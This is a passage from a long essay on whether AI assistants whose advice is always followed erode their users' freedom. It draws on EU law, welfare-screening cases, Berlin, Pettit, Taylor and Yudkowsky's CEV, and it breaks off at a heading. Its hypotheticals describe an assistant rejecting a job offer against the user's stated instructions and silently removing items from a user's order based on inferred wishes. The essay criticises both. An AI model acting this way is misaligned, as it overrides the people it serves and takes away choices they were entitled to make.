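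Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets design requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many of those used to assess creditworthiness, select job applicants or decide who receives public benefits. Developers must build them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

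Article 14 is unusual in naming a psychological tendency, automation bias, and the experiments on wrong AI advice suggest that legislators chose the right one. It is less certain that being aware of the bias helps, since telling investors about a chatbot's commercial interest did little to weaken its influence. A company could satisfy this part of Article 14 with a good manual and a training course and still employ overseers who accept every recommendation. The British test would be more likely to identify them because it applies to particular decisions, but only after someone has been refused something and complained.

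### What is in force in December 2026

Article 22 still applies in the EU in its original form, but in 2025 the European Commission proposed changing it as part of the "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The proposal would turn the right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It would also specify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

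This second change matters for loans and jobs. A bank that has to show automation is necessary can struggle to do so if its staff could handle the loan applications. Under the proposal, that would no longer count against the bank.

National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, resisted part of the plan. In *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed a first compromise that removed several of the changes it considered most dangerous, including the one to Article 22, but still wanted the package rejected. Article 22 then returned in the Council's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026). That draft restores the wording about a right, but under its explanatory text a controller, the organisation responsible for the data, may still automate a decision that a human could also take. Where several automated methods work equally well, the controller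 should use the least intrusive.

The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"), expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February, and negotiations can begin only after that. The existing rules remain fully in force until the negotiations produce a final text, according to a law-firm note published by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce.

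The part of the omnibus that concerns the AI Act is already law. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that its postponed deadlines have applied since July. High-risk systems in areas such as credit and employment must meet their obligations from 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products must do so from 2 August 2028 (Digital Watch, *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*). Article 14 therefore does not yet bind the developers of these systems.

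### Two offices where staff could overrule the software

Poland tried an early version of human oversight. From 2014, its job centres used a computerised 24-question interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles. The profile determined what help a person could get, and those in the third could get very little. The clerk who conducted the interview was allowed to change the result.

According to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights organisation that studied the system, clerks overruled the profile in 0.58% of cases. Clerks might also rarely overrule a system that gave excellent advice, so the low rate alone does not show that they had stopped deciding. Other evidence suggests they had. Clerks had little time for each person and worried about how their superiors would react to a change, and many job centres did not consider the profiling useful. However, a clerk who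 typed in the answers could influence the profile without overruling it, and override statistics would not record that.

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the profiling in 2018 because a ministerial regulation, rather than a statute, set out which data the job centres collected. The tribunal did not base its ruling on the clerks' token role. The government abandoned the profiling the following year.

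Much better data come from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide which reports of suspected child abuse and neglect to investigate. Since 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that predicts the risk that the child will later be removed from home. The county investigates the cases with the highest scores unless a supervisor approves an exception. A team led by Hao-Fei Cheng found in 2022 that the workers disagreed with the score about a third of the time. The share of cases they selected for investigation was 9 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. The gap would have been 20 points if the county had followed the software alone.

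Workers who disagreed with the score that often were not simply rubber-stamping it, but they may not have disagreed in the right cases. Some evidence on this comes from a period when a technical fault made the software miscalculate part of its input and show wrong scores for some calls. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later worked out the correct scores. They reported in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

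This comes close to the counterfactual test of whether someone would notice a bad recommendation and refuse it. The workers did not know about the fault, so they cannot have been pretending to be independent. They could also compare the score with the caller's account, which they had heard, and the family's records, which they could look up, whereas the employee who clicks "confirm" on 1,000 loan refusals sees little beyond the score.

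### Does requiring a human make matters worse?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks such laws can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examines 41 of these policies from around the world. He argues that most of them assume people can tell when an algorithm is wrong, although research repeatedly finds that people are poor at this. They follow bad advice, and when they depart from advice they often make the decision worse or less fair.

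He next argues that policies intended to restrain automation can make it easier to introduce. An agency that wants to use a doubtful system can answer critics by promising that a human will check its output, then put the system into use without fixing its faults. If it later harms someone, the clerk who missed the error is blamed rather than the officials who bought the software.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the task at all before adopting a system, and to present evidence that people can oversee the system in the way the agency proposes. The public or its representatives would then review that justification and could reject it.

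Supporters of human oversight can reply that he describes oversight done badly, and that reviewers with training, enough time and real power to depart from the software will catch errors that no one foresaw. The Allegheny case supports them, because the score's designers had not planned for a malfunction. The Polish case is also consistent with their reply, since the clerks lacked time and had reason to fear the consequences of departing from the software.

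But the power to depart from a recommendation can also introduce unfairness. After Kentucky told judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, the economist Alex Albright found that they overrode the recommended leniency more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. Training and time might reduce this disparity, but that isn't guaranteed.

The reply shows that real oversight is possible, and Allegheny is a good example. It does not show that a law can produce such oversight by requiring it, so Green's argument still holds on that point. An organisation that relies on its reviewers could at least test them by deliberately repeating what happened by accident in Allegheny, using invented files, and counting how many wrong scores they catch. A court would learn more from that count than from an override rate or a written policy.

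### Advice to oneself

These rules would not help Ruth much. They cover organisations that make decisions about a person, whereas her assistant advises her on her own decisions. SCHUFA involved an agency that calculated the score, a lender that relied on it and a consumer who bore the result. Ruth both relies on the recommendation and bears the result, so if she "draws strongly" on it, as the lender did on the score, she is making a decision only about herself.

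Even if a court stretched Article 22 to cover her, it would not help her much either. If she gave explicit consent when she signed up, as most users would, one of the three exceptions would apply. She would still have a right to human intervention, but she is already the human making the decision. Article 14 of the AI Act would cover software that an employer uses to choose between her and other applicants, but generally not an assistant that tells her whether to take the job. She keeps her other rights over her data, and EU platform rules give users some choice over how recommender systems rank content, but neither depends on whether she thinks about the advice she gets.

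We can still apply the criteria to Ruth. A reviewer should be competent to judge the case, consider the relevant information and be able to change the outcome. If Ruth stopped thinking around the tenth recommendation, her approval of the other 90 was no more than the symbolic act that the Amsterdam court found at Uber. A bank that reviews applications this way wrongs the applicants, who can complain. To give Ruth similar protection, a regulator would have to check how carefully she runs her own life, which would itself be paternalistic.

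## Does an always-followed system reduce freedom from interference?

Rules about automated decisions do little for Ruth, because she decides only about herself. She may still be less free than she was a year ago. The view of freedom most favourable to her assistant is that a person is free as long as other people do not interfere with what she could do. Nobody forced Ruth to follow the assistant.

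### Berlin's account

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave this account its best-known form in his 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford, *Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin, 1959), which distinguishes negative from positive liberty. A person's negative liberty is the size of the area in which she can act without interference by others. Positive liberty concerns who or what controls the things she does.

A person lacks negative liberty only to the extent that other people prevent her from doing what she could otherwise do, so inability alone does not count. Berlin says it would be eccentric to call a man coerced because he cannot jump ten feet in the air or understand the darker pages of Hegel. If Ruth relies on the assistant because the medical studies about her knee are too hard for her to understand, she has lost no negative liberty.

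Poverty is a less obvious case. Someone may be too poor to buy a loaf of bread that no law forbids him to buy. Berlin thinks this man can call himself unfree only if he believes that other people's arrangements keep him poor, so the answer depends on a theory about the causes of poverty. Omissions by software raise the same difficulty. No one has interfered with Ruth if the assistant leaves out a treatment because nobody has published anything about it, but someone has if the company told it to leave out treatments that make users anxious. The case is harder if the company trained the assistant on what earlier users found helpful and nobody there thought about knee treatments. Berlin's text supports either answer. He writes that coercion implies deliberate interference, but soon afterwards he counts the part that other people play "with or without the intention of doing so".

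An option counts towards negative liberty even if the person never uses it. Suppose Ruth would never take a job in Norwich, and the assistant deletes every message from employers there. She ends up in the same job she would have taken anyway, but she is less free, because without the deletions she could have gone to Norwich if she had changed her mind. In an introduction he added to the lecture in 1969, Berlin explained that freedom cannot simply mean getting what one wants, because a tyrant could then free his subjects by teaching them to want only what he allowed. Ruth's wants may have changed during a year of advice, so her contentment does not show that all her options stayed open.

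Good intentions do not preserve negative liberty either. Berlin objects to blocking every door but one in front of a person, "no matter how noble the prospect upon which it opens". But in a 1962 television interview, included on the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's web page about the lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he accepted controlling people to protect the freedom of others, or to provide goods such as security or peace whether or not people want them. A company might therefore be able to justify closing some of Ruth's options for her own good, but she would still be less free than before.

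### What fills each place

MacCallum (1967), in *Negative and Positive Freedom*, argues that Berlin's two concepts are really one. Every claim about a person's freedom has the same form:

*x* is free from *y* to do (or become) *z*

Here *x* is a person, *y* is an obstacle, and *z* is something the person might do or become. MacCallum's example is the claim that Smith is free to leave the country. This may mean only that no law stops him. But Smith may also have promised to stay, or lack the money for a ticket, and whether he is free to leave depends on which of these count as obstacles. On this view, people who seem to disagree about the nature of freedom are disagreeing about what may count as *x*, *y* or *z*.

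The historian Skinner's *A Third Concept of Liberty* describes the belief in a single formula as one of the most widely accepted claims in current discussions of liberty. Berlin rejected it. According to Open University teaching material, he replied that some important cases do not fit the formula. A man in chains may want only to be rid of them, with no idea what he will do next. Ruth might likewise want the company out of her affairs without wanting to do anything it prevents. The formula is still useful for most of her choices, because it requires anyone who says the assistant makes her less free to name the obstacle.

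In the following cases, *x* is always Ruth:

| What happens | *y*, the possible obstacle | *z*, what she might do | Interference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant recommends physiotherapy | None | Have surgery | No |
| The assistant leaves out a third treatment | The company's filter | Have the third treatment | Only if she has no other way to learn of it |
| Her insurer charges £300 more if she refuses the advice | The charge | Have surgery and keep the £300 | Yes |
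| The assistant turns down a job offer without asking her | The lost offer | Take the job | Yes |

Advice doesn't remove any of a person's options, however often she follows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* begins with a driver who turns left at a fork and then right at a crossroads. There are no roadblocks and nobody forces her to go either way, so she seems completely free. The same roads would be open to her if she were following a satnav at every turn.

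An omission is harder to classify, because its effect depends on what else the person knows. If Ruth's surgeon mentions the third treatment, the omission doesn't affect what she can do. If the assistant also filters her messages and chooses her surgeon, she may never hear of it. The same filter limits a user who relies on the assistant for everything much more than one who asks around. A strict defender of negative liberty could answer that Ruth limited herself, since she could have looked elsewhere. That answer is reasonable if the company overlooked the treatment, but weak if the company hid it because it expected users like Ruth not to look.

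The insurer's charge still allows her to have surgery, but it prevents her from both having it and keeping the £300, which she could do before. A £3 charge would interfere in the same way, though trivially, so this kind of interference comes in degrees. The unease she may feel about going against advice is different, because nobody imposes it on her. Designers could impose a similar burden, however, by making her confirm every refusal three times.

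Whether Ruth can undo an assistant's action matters a great deal. She can cancel an appointment with a phone call. But if the assistant turns down a job and the employer hires someone else, she permanently loses that option, even if she would have turned the job down herself.

### Steering without closing an option

A system can also influence a choice without hiding or removing any option. In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the word "hypernudge" for nudges that use data about a person and keep adjusting to her. A cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level uses the same fixed arrangement for everyone. An assistant could learn that Ruth agrees to most things after ten at night, and to almost anything that would please her mother, then time and word its recommendations accordingly. Yeung considers hypernudges far more powerful than fixed nudges.

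Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) object to such methods as manipulation, which they define as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Someone who persuades Ruth gives her reasons she can examine, while someone who threatens her leaves her no acceptable alternative, but she knows what is happening. Manipulation works because she does not notice it, so nothing prompts her to resist.

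Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) argue in *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology* that many digital platforms condition their users much as casinos do, by rewarding certain behaviour until people become dependent on it. The users keep all their options, but their choices may no longer express what they really want. Rubel and colleagues conclude that freedom has to include the quality of a person's agency as well as the absence of interference.

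Berlin's lecture gives some support for calling this interference. He lists "the mass hypnosis of custom or organized propaganda" among the things people resist in the name of negative liberty, even though propaganda doesn't remove any options. But he defines negative liberty in terms of what other people prevent a person from doing, and nobody has prevented Ruth from having surgery.

The two sides disagree about what *z* is in MacCallum's formula. A recommendation timed for late at night is not an obstacle if *z* is "have surgery", but it may well be one if *z* is "choose between surgery and physiotherapy on their merits". Steering reduces Ruth's freedom only if *z* covers how she chooses as well as what she chooses. The formula allows this, but someone who fills in *z* this way is already asking what controls her decisions, which was Berlin's question about positive liberty.

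Suppose next that the assistant hides nothing. It tells Ruth that it listed physiotherapy first, waited until the evening to raise the subject, and mentioned her mother because this tends to work. If manipulation means hidden influence, the assistant is no longer manipulating her.

The philosopher Michael Klenk thinks that people manipulate someone when they choose a method of influence because it works, without caring whether it helps her see what reasons she has. On this view, manipulation does not have to be hidden, and openness can itself be a method of manipulation. A company might write ten true explanations for a recommendation, test them on users, and keep the one that gets the most people to agree. If that explanation covers the risks in less detail than the others, Ruth has received a true and open explanation that the company selected without caring whether it would help her decide.

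Klenk's account explains why disclosure may not be enough, but it depends on the company's attitude. Two companies could show Ruth the same sentence, one because it was the clearest and the other because it sold best, and only the second would be manipulating her. She can do the same things in both cases, so her negative liberty is the same. In a 2024 commentary on Klenk, Ulrik Franke applies Berlin's two concepts and finds that the worry about manipulative transparency fits positive liberty. If so, open steering may wrong Ruth without interfering with her. Lies and hidden options fit negative liberty much more easily, because Ruth cannot choose a treatment if the assistant has convinced her that it does not exist.

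### A master who never interferes

Berlin defined negative liberty by how far control over a person extends, not by who exercises it. He noted that a despot who leaves his subjects alone may therefore allow them more negative liberty than a democracy would.

Republican philosophers, named for a tradition of thought about free citizens and not for a political party, reject the definition for this reason. Their standard example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave does as he likes, so he seems free on the negative account. But the master could interfere at any moment, and the slave has to hope that the master's mood does not change. Republicans call this domination, which a person suffers when someone else has unchecked power to interfere with her, whether or not they use it.

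Philip Pettit, a leading republican philosopher, holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it can (1) interfere, (2) with impunity and at will, (3) in certain choices that the other could make. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies these three conditions to social media and targeted advertising. Pettit adds that open doors do not make a person free if a doorkeeper could shut, block or hide one of them with little trouble to himself.

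Ruth's provider appears to meet the conditions. It can change the assistant overnight to leave out some treatments or favour certain employers, without having to ask her. Rubel and colleagues quote Pettit's requirement that interference be "absent over variations in how far others are hostile or friendly". The present managers may be scrupulous, but that would not protect Ruth if someone less scrupulous bought the company.

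The power to interfere can change people's behaviour even when nobody uses it. Hamilton describes a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window because he fears that ring advertisements will appear on other devices and spoil the surprise. Nobody has stopped him, but he has adapted to a system he cannot control, much as the slave flatters his master. Ruth might similarly avoid telling the assistant about her doubts in case they affect what it shows her later.

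Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, finds three sources of this power in AI systems used in areas such as healthcare and public administration. Developers and the organisations that deploy the systems make decisions that affect everyone else. The systems are often too opaque for anyone to hold these organisations to account. Wider social structures strengthen the developers while making it harder for other people to challenge them. All three would apply to a personal assistant too. The opacity is especially important for Ruth, because she might not be able to tell that the assistant's advice had changed.

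Republicans and defenders of negative liberty also disagree about restrictions that people ask for. Pettit considers an alcoholic who is grateful to a friend for locking the drinks cupboard. On Berlin's account, the lock removes an option even if the man welcomes it, but on the republican account he is no less free if he controls the arrangement. By the same reasoning, republicans can accept an assistant that blocks gambling sites at Ruth's request, as long as its provider cannot block anything else without her agreement.

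### Does the power to change advice amount to domination?

The republican argument does not cover honest advice, because domination is the power to interfere and honest advice is not interference. If the provider could only change its honest opinion about Ruth's knee, it would have no more power over her than a newspaper columnist whose views she always adopts. Hamilton considers a version of this objection, that newspapers and television can shape opinion too, and accepts that a republican could criticise them on the same grounds. It would be better to limit the claim to the provider's power to hide options, deceive Ruth or act on her accounts. An assistant that selects and acts gives the provider all of these powers.

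Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, whom Hamilton cites as defenders of non-interference, think the negative account can deal with the kindly master unaided. They argue that a master's power reduces negative liberty because it makes interference more likely and rules out certain combinations of actions. The slave can go for a walk, for example, but perhaps he cannot insult his master and then go for a walk. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the provider will tilt Ruth's advice towards firms that pay it. Carter and Kramer could say that this chance slightly reduces her freedom. A republican would say that she is dominated all year, even if the provider never tilts the advice. The two sides disagree about whether her dependence on the provider's goodwill matters when that goodwill is very reliable.

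Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose work Hamilton discusses, think that automation could reduce domination. An algorithm has no will and does not get tired or angry, so someone who applies to it for a loan does not depend on an official's mood. They add that this holds only if the people affected can contest the result and the system does not simply carry out the will of its creators. Ruth's assistant may have no moods, but its provider has commercial aims and can build them into the assistant.

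### Leaving, competition and law

The simplest defense of the provider is that Ruth, unlike a slave, can leave, and a person who can leave a master without losing anything hardly has a master. Hamilton replies that data collection is now so widespread that avoiding it would mean disconnecting almost entirely from the internet, even for work. Hamilton also argues that someone who does leave still lives under politicians and laws that other people chose while influenced by the algorithms.

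Neither answer fits Ruth's case very well. She can give up one assistant without giving up the internet, and her knee is not a political matter. A better answer is that leaving gets harder the longer she stays, because the assistant handles more and more of her affairs and another company's assistant would have no information about her.

Competition might also restrain the provider, since a company that gives bad advice should lose customers. Suppose, for illustration, that each user is worth £200 a year to the company, and that tilting the advice in its own favour would bring in another £20 from each user who stayed. Tilting would be profitable unless more than about 9% of users left because of it. Users would have to notice the tilt to leave because of it, and those who no longer examine the advice are the least likely to notice. An always-followed system therefore weakens competition as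 a check on the provider. A few careful users could protect everyone else, but not if the company can identify them and tilt only the advice it gives to others.

Law can do more because it does not rely on each user to notice. Hamilton points to two EU laws, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, which limit how large companies build up data and require them to do more about the content on their platforms. He thinks some controls that companies offer, such as a "Not Interested" button or the option to stop an app from tracking its user, also give people a little power. He doubts that national governments can keep up, since the companies operate across borders and change their products quickly. Maas is sceptical of remedies that focus on the software. In her view, making a system easier to explain or voluntarily consulting users does not reduce the developer's power. Under her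 proposal, "design for non-domination", developers would also take legal and economic structures into account.

These replies weaken the republican objection but do not remove it. Pettit defines domination by the extent to which one party has power over another, so it comes in degrees. A provider that faces an independent audit, a real penalty for tilting its advice and a rival to which Ruth could easily move her records has much less power over her than one that faces none of these.

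### Ruth's year by this measure

Suppose that 90 of Ruth's 100 recommendations were plain advice. In another seven, the company had deliberately left out an option she had no other way of discovering. In the last three, the assistant acted before she saw the recommendation, and she could not undo the result. By Berlin's definition, other people interfered with ten of her choices. This interference is serious, and she would have missed it if she had asked only whether she was happy with the results.

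For the other 90, whether she thought about the advice makes no difference to her negative liberty. Amir, who worked through every recommendation before agreeing, and Carl, who agreed without reading, had the same options and so the same negative liberty. The republican account can distinguish them slightly, since a provider that wanted to mislead Amir would have to get past his checks. But as Rubel and colleagues point out, it too largely leaves out how people come to make their choices. Even if Carl's provider were honest, closely regulated and easy to leave, he would still be accepting recommendations about his life without thinking about them.

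Berlin distinguished the question "Who governs me?" from the question of how far government interferes with me. Even if government hardly interfered with Carl at all, he would still have trouble saying who governs him.

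## Does an always-followed system serve or displace self-mastery?

Carl cannot easily say who governs him. Positive liberty is concerned with that question, and it begins with the wish to be one's own master. A person who is her own master acts on purposes she has formed herself and can explain her choices by her own ideas. In Berlin's words, she is "deciding, not being decided for". If she follows an assistant's every recommendation, she seems to lose this self-mastery. However, self-mastery faces threats besides other people, and an assistant can help with some of them.

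### Help with one's own aims

In a story from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a driver turns left at a fork and right at a crossroads, with every road open to her. She is still unfree in the positive sense because she cannot control a passion she would rather be rid of, and it keeps her from pursuing what she recognises as her true interests.

Suppose Dan drinks on most evenings and wants to cut down to one evening a week. On his own, he manages this in 15 weeks of the year. He then tells an assistant to leave wine out of his grocery order, suggest a walk at six and remind him of his limit whenever he goes near a pub. He follows nearly all of its suggestions, and as a result he acts on his own considered aim in 40 weeks of the year. Similarly, if Ruth wants to save £200 a month but usually spends it, an assistant that moves the money on payday carries out her decision before she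 is tempted to abandon it.

People have always arranged their surroundings to protect their resolutions, for instance by not keeping biscuits in the house, and nobody thinks they lose their self-mastery by doing so. A critic could say that the assistant now controls Dan's drinking, since he might go back to drinking as much as before without it, but Dan set the limit himself and can change it. Suppose instead that he had never mentioned his drinking, and the assistant inferred from his searches for hangover cures that he really wanted to stop. If it quietly dropped wine from his order, he might end up drinking just as little. But anyone defending the assistant would have to make a claim about what Dan really wants, and Berlin thought such claims were dangerous.

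### From self-mastery to obedience

Berlin describes how several European philosophers turned the wish to be one's own master into an argument for obeying others. The argument has six steps:

1. A person wishes to be her own master.
2. Her passions can enslave her just as other people can. When she resists a passion, she becomes aware of one part of herself that gives orders and another that has to obey.
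3. She identifies with the part that gives orders. This becomes her "real" or higher self, and her impulses and immediate pleasures make up a lower one.
4. The higher self wants whatever reason would choose. If every genuine question has one true answer, reason gives everyone the same answer.
5. Other people may know this answer better than she does, so they can speak for her higher self even while she protests.
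6. When they force her to comply, they carry out her own real will. They have therefore not coerced her, and she is free.

In some versions, the real self is a church, a nation or a class, which imposes its will on its members for the sake of their own higher freedom.

Berlin accepts much of this. He later called positive liberty a valid universal goal, and he grants that one person may know what is good for another who does not. He also grants that forcing people for their own good can benefit them and widen their liberty. He mentions Mill's example of stopping a man from crossing a bridge that is about to collapse, when there is no time to warn him.

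Berlin's main objection is to the last step. Suppose officials vaccinate Ruth against her will because they think it is good for her. They have overridden her and owe her a justification. If they claim instead that she has willed the vaccination without knowing it, then on their account they have not overridden her and have nothing to justify. Berlin calls this a "monstrous impersonation", which equates what a person would choose if he were different with what he actually chooses.

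He also doubts that all rational aims fit into one harmonious pattern. If two good lives can conflict, as Ruth's career and her life near her mother may, no expert can deduce by reason alone which one she must really want. Kant, who influenced some of these philosophers, had insisted that people are made free by knowing why they ought to act in a certain way. On Berlin's reading, nobody could do this for another person.

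The philosophers Berlin criticises nevertheless had a good account of how a person can follow someone else's plan and remain free. A musician who understands a score and has made the composer's aims her own doesn't feel that she is obeying when she plays it. A schoolboy who accepts a theorem on authority feels that it is imposed on him until he understands the proof. Amir is like the musician when he works through a recommendation and adopts the reasons for it, and it then hardly matters who thought of them first. Carl is like the schoolboy before he understands the proof, because he never examines the reasons for the recommendations he follows.

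In his 1962 television interview, Berlin said that the wish for self-government can lead people to stop minding how much their rulers pry into their lives, if they feel that those rulers are sympathetic to them or "understand my interests". He was thinking of states such as the Soviet Union. Ruth has given her assistant her messages, bank records and health data for a similar reason, although nobody forced her to.

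### Taylor on being wrong about oneself

Someone could block Berlin's argument at the start by holding that a person is always the final authority on what she wants. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argues in his 1979 essay *What's wrong with negative liberty* that this gives up too much.

He compares London with Albania, then a Communist dictatorship that suppressed religion. Albania had fewer traffic lights, so a count of restricted actions might show that Albanians were freer than Londoners. Nobody would accept that result, because worshipping matters more to people than driving through a junction without stopping. So to judge how free someone is, we have to rank her purposes by importance.

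Once we do this, feelings can count as obstacles too. An irrational fear of public speaking can keep someone out of a career she would find fulfilling, and spite can ruin a relationship she values. She can also be wrong about which of her feelings are obstacles, because it is easy to mistake fear for good sense. Taylor concludes that freedom involves exercising capacities such as self-understanding and self-control, as well as having opportunities.

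Suppose Ruth turns down a job and says she wants to stay near her mother. Her assistant's records show that she has turned down four jobs in six years. All four involved giving presentations, but only one was far away. She may be wrong about her motive, and the assistant has evidence she has overlooked.

Taylor does not conclude that the assistant, or anyone else, may decide for her. He thinks people fulfil themselves in different and original ways, so no official body could have a doctrine or technique for putting everyone right. People who know someone intimately and are wiser than she is may still advise her. According to *Taylor y Berlin sobre la cuestión de la libertad* (2007) ("Taylor and Berlin on the question of liberty"), he believes this concern with self-realisation can be part of a liberal view and need not lead to oppressive collectivism.

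Ruth's mistake about her motive also does not justify letting others decide for her. It does not show that the assistant is right about what she should do, and even if the assistant is right, it has no authority to act for her. Taylor's distinction between an intimate adviser and an official technique is hard to apply here, because the assistant has the kind of knowledge about Ruth that a friend might have but applies the same technique to millions of people. That knowledge is a good reason for it to mention the four jobs, but not to accept the next one in her name.

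### Acting on what a person would want

Designers who do not want to rely on the idea of a higher self can build a system that acts on what a person would want if she were better informed. This sounds more modest, and sometimes it is. If Ruth asks for a train that no longer runs, she would want to know, and an assistant that books the next train is hardly passing off its own choice as hers.

The problem begins when a system treats what a person would want as what she already wants. Suppose the assistant turns down a job offer that Ruth had said she would accept. It could report that it went against her instructions because it predicted that the job would make her unhappy. Ruth could then complain, ask for its reasons and point out what it had overlooked. Or it could report that it turned the job down because this was what she really wanted. To object to that, she would have to dispute the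 system's claim to know her mind better than she does.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the idea from one person to all of humankind. He worked at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and was considering what goal programmers should give an AI far more capable than people.

Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Someone who hands Fred box A has respected his decision but has not helped him. Yudkowsky says that in one sense Fred wants box B, and he calls this Fred's volition.

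The AI would extrapolate everyone's volition, which means predicting what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. For example, it might predict what someone would think after a year of reflection or fifty more years of life. It would act where many people's predicted wishes strongly agreed, which is what "coherent" means here.

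The phrase about the people we wish we were covers cases like those that interested Taylor. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect others. He is actually acting out of hatred, though he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. Yudkowsky would say that the killing is not part of Fred's volition, because Fred would be horrified by it if he had less hatred.

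Predictions of a person's wishes differ in what Yudkowsky calls "distance", which is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to her now. At a short distance, she would readily agree once it was explained. At a medium distance, she would agree only after long education and argument, and at a long distance, she would find the wish incomprehensible. Predictions can also have "spread", if her wishes could develop in many ways, or "muddle", if her wishes contradict each other.

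Yudkowsky proposes several safeguards:

- Where the predictions diverge, the AI leaves people's options open. If they are too chaotic, it does not guess, but asks a programmer or shuts down.
- It needs much stronger evidence to steer people towards something than to stop them from doing something they would regret. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. The AI should not encourage everyone to eat cheesecake now, but it might prevent people from destroying it.
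- Before the AI takes effect, a "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.
- The programmers may switch the AI off before a final point, but they may not adjust it to get results they prefer.

Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky softens the rule about cheesecake, treating it as something the AI might adopt rather than something programmers should necessarily build in. He worries that building it in would make their first attempt too hard to replace. He is also unsure whether a Last Judge is needed, and warns that he might scrap the whole proposal within a year.

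### Does the proposal make the move Berlin feared?

Yudkowsky separates what people decide from what they would want at their best, and would have a more knowledgeable AI act on the latter. He also works with a collective will, like the philosophers who enlarged the real self into a nation or a church. In a mailing-list message, *Collective Volition* (2004), he wrote that the AI "defines itself as an approximation to collective volition". He considers it an advantage that humanity never hands its destiny to an outside god. But if the AI's acts are humanity's own, people who object to them are apparently objecting to themselves, and Yudkowsky says it would be silly to argue with one's own extrapolated volition. He also guesses that showing people the AI's reasoning would harm them, because they should work out their own philosophies.

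In other ways Yudkowsky avoids the move. He does not assume that everyone's aims fit together, and he accepts that humanity may turn out to want nothing coherent, in which case the AI must not force an answer. The standard for improving a person's wishes comes from that person, not from reason in general. He denies that the result would have moral authority and writes that he would have no obligation to change his mind if he disagreed with it. He admits that the majority's predicted wishes could override a minority and is willing to call this coercion.

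His treatment of people who disagree respects Berlin's distinction, since he does not claim that they have secretly agreed. But he blurs the distinction when he describes rule by the AI as humanity governing itself. This does little harm in the case of the boxes, because Fred would agree as soon as he looked inside. It matters more when a person would have to change a great deal before agreeing. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a forum post, contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist absorbed in an abstract mathematical problem. Even if the hunter-gatherer could grow into the scientist, it would be odd to say that he already wants to solve the problem.

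Yudkowsky sets a much stricter limit for dealings between people. A person who wants to help a friend should not extrapolate the friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". His reasons are that people predict one another too unreliably and are too inclined to interfere for others' good. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he writes that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf.

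He thinks different precautions apply to his imagined AI, but Ruth's assistant should keep to the limit that applies to friends. Digital twins predicted individuals poorly on unfamiliar questions, and a company can have commercial reasons to interfere that most friends don't. The assistant may tell Ruth that her train no longer runs, or argue that she is avoiding presentations, but if she still disagrees after hearing the argument, it should do as she asks.

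### Positive alignment and the question of authority

Much of the research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act in line with human aims, focuses on preventing harm. But an assistant can obey every safety rule and still flatter its users or waste their time. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) propose that AI should also support human flourishing. They compare this change to one in psychology, which long concentrated on mental illness before some researchers began to study what makes a life go well.

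Flourishing, as they use the word, includes health, meaning, character and close relationships, and it varies between cultures and people. They acknowledge that a system built to promote it "risks morphing into paternalism". The danger is greatest if the system has hidden moral assumptions, pushes users towards a narrow set of values and presents this as kindness.

To avoid this, they want individuals and communities to decide which goals a system pursues. One person may want software that just follows instructions, while another may choose a system that holds her to her long-term plans. Laukkonen and colleagues use the term "consented guidance" for cases where users authorise a system to bring their immediate actions into line with their higher-order goals, as Dan does when he asks for help with his drinking. They use "technocratic imposition" for cases where others define or enforce those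 goals, such as when the assistant decides on its own that Dan ought to stop.

They do not claim a full solution, and they describe the problem of aligning people with one another as unsolved. They favour governing these systems through many legitimate centres of oversight rather than one. But the distinction between guidance and imposition does not determine which centre has authority when the centres disagree. A religious community might choose an assistant that encourages its members to stay, while one member wants help to leave. If both have a right to choose the goals, someone still has to decide whose choice takes priority.

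Consent also leaves open how to interpret a goal. Suppose Ruth authorises the assistant to help her be a good daughter, but she hasn't decided whether a good daughter can move to another city. If the assistant decides this for her, it has defined part of her goal, although she consented only to help in pursuing it.

### Three tests for telling help from substitution

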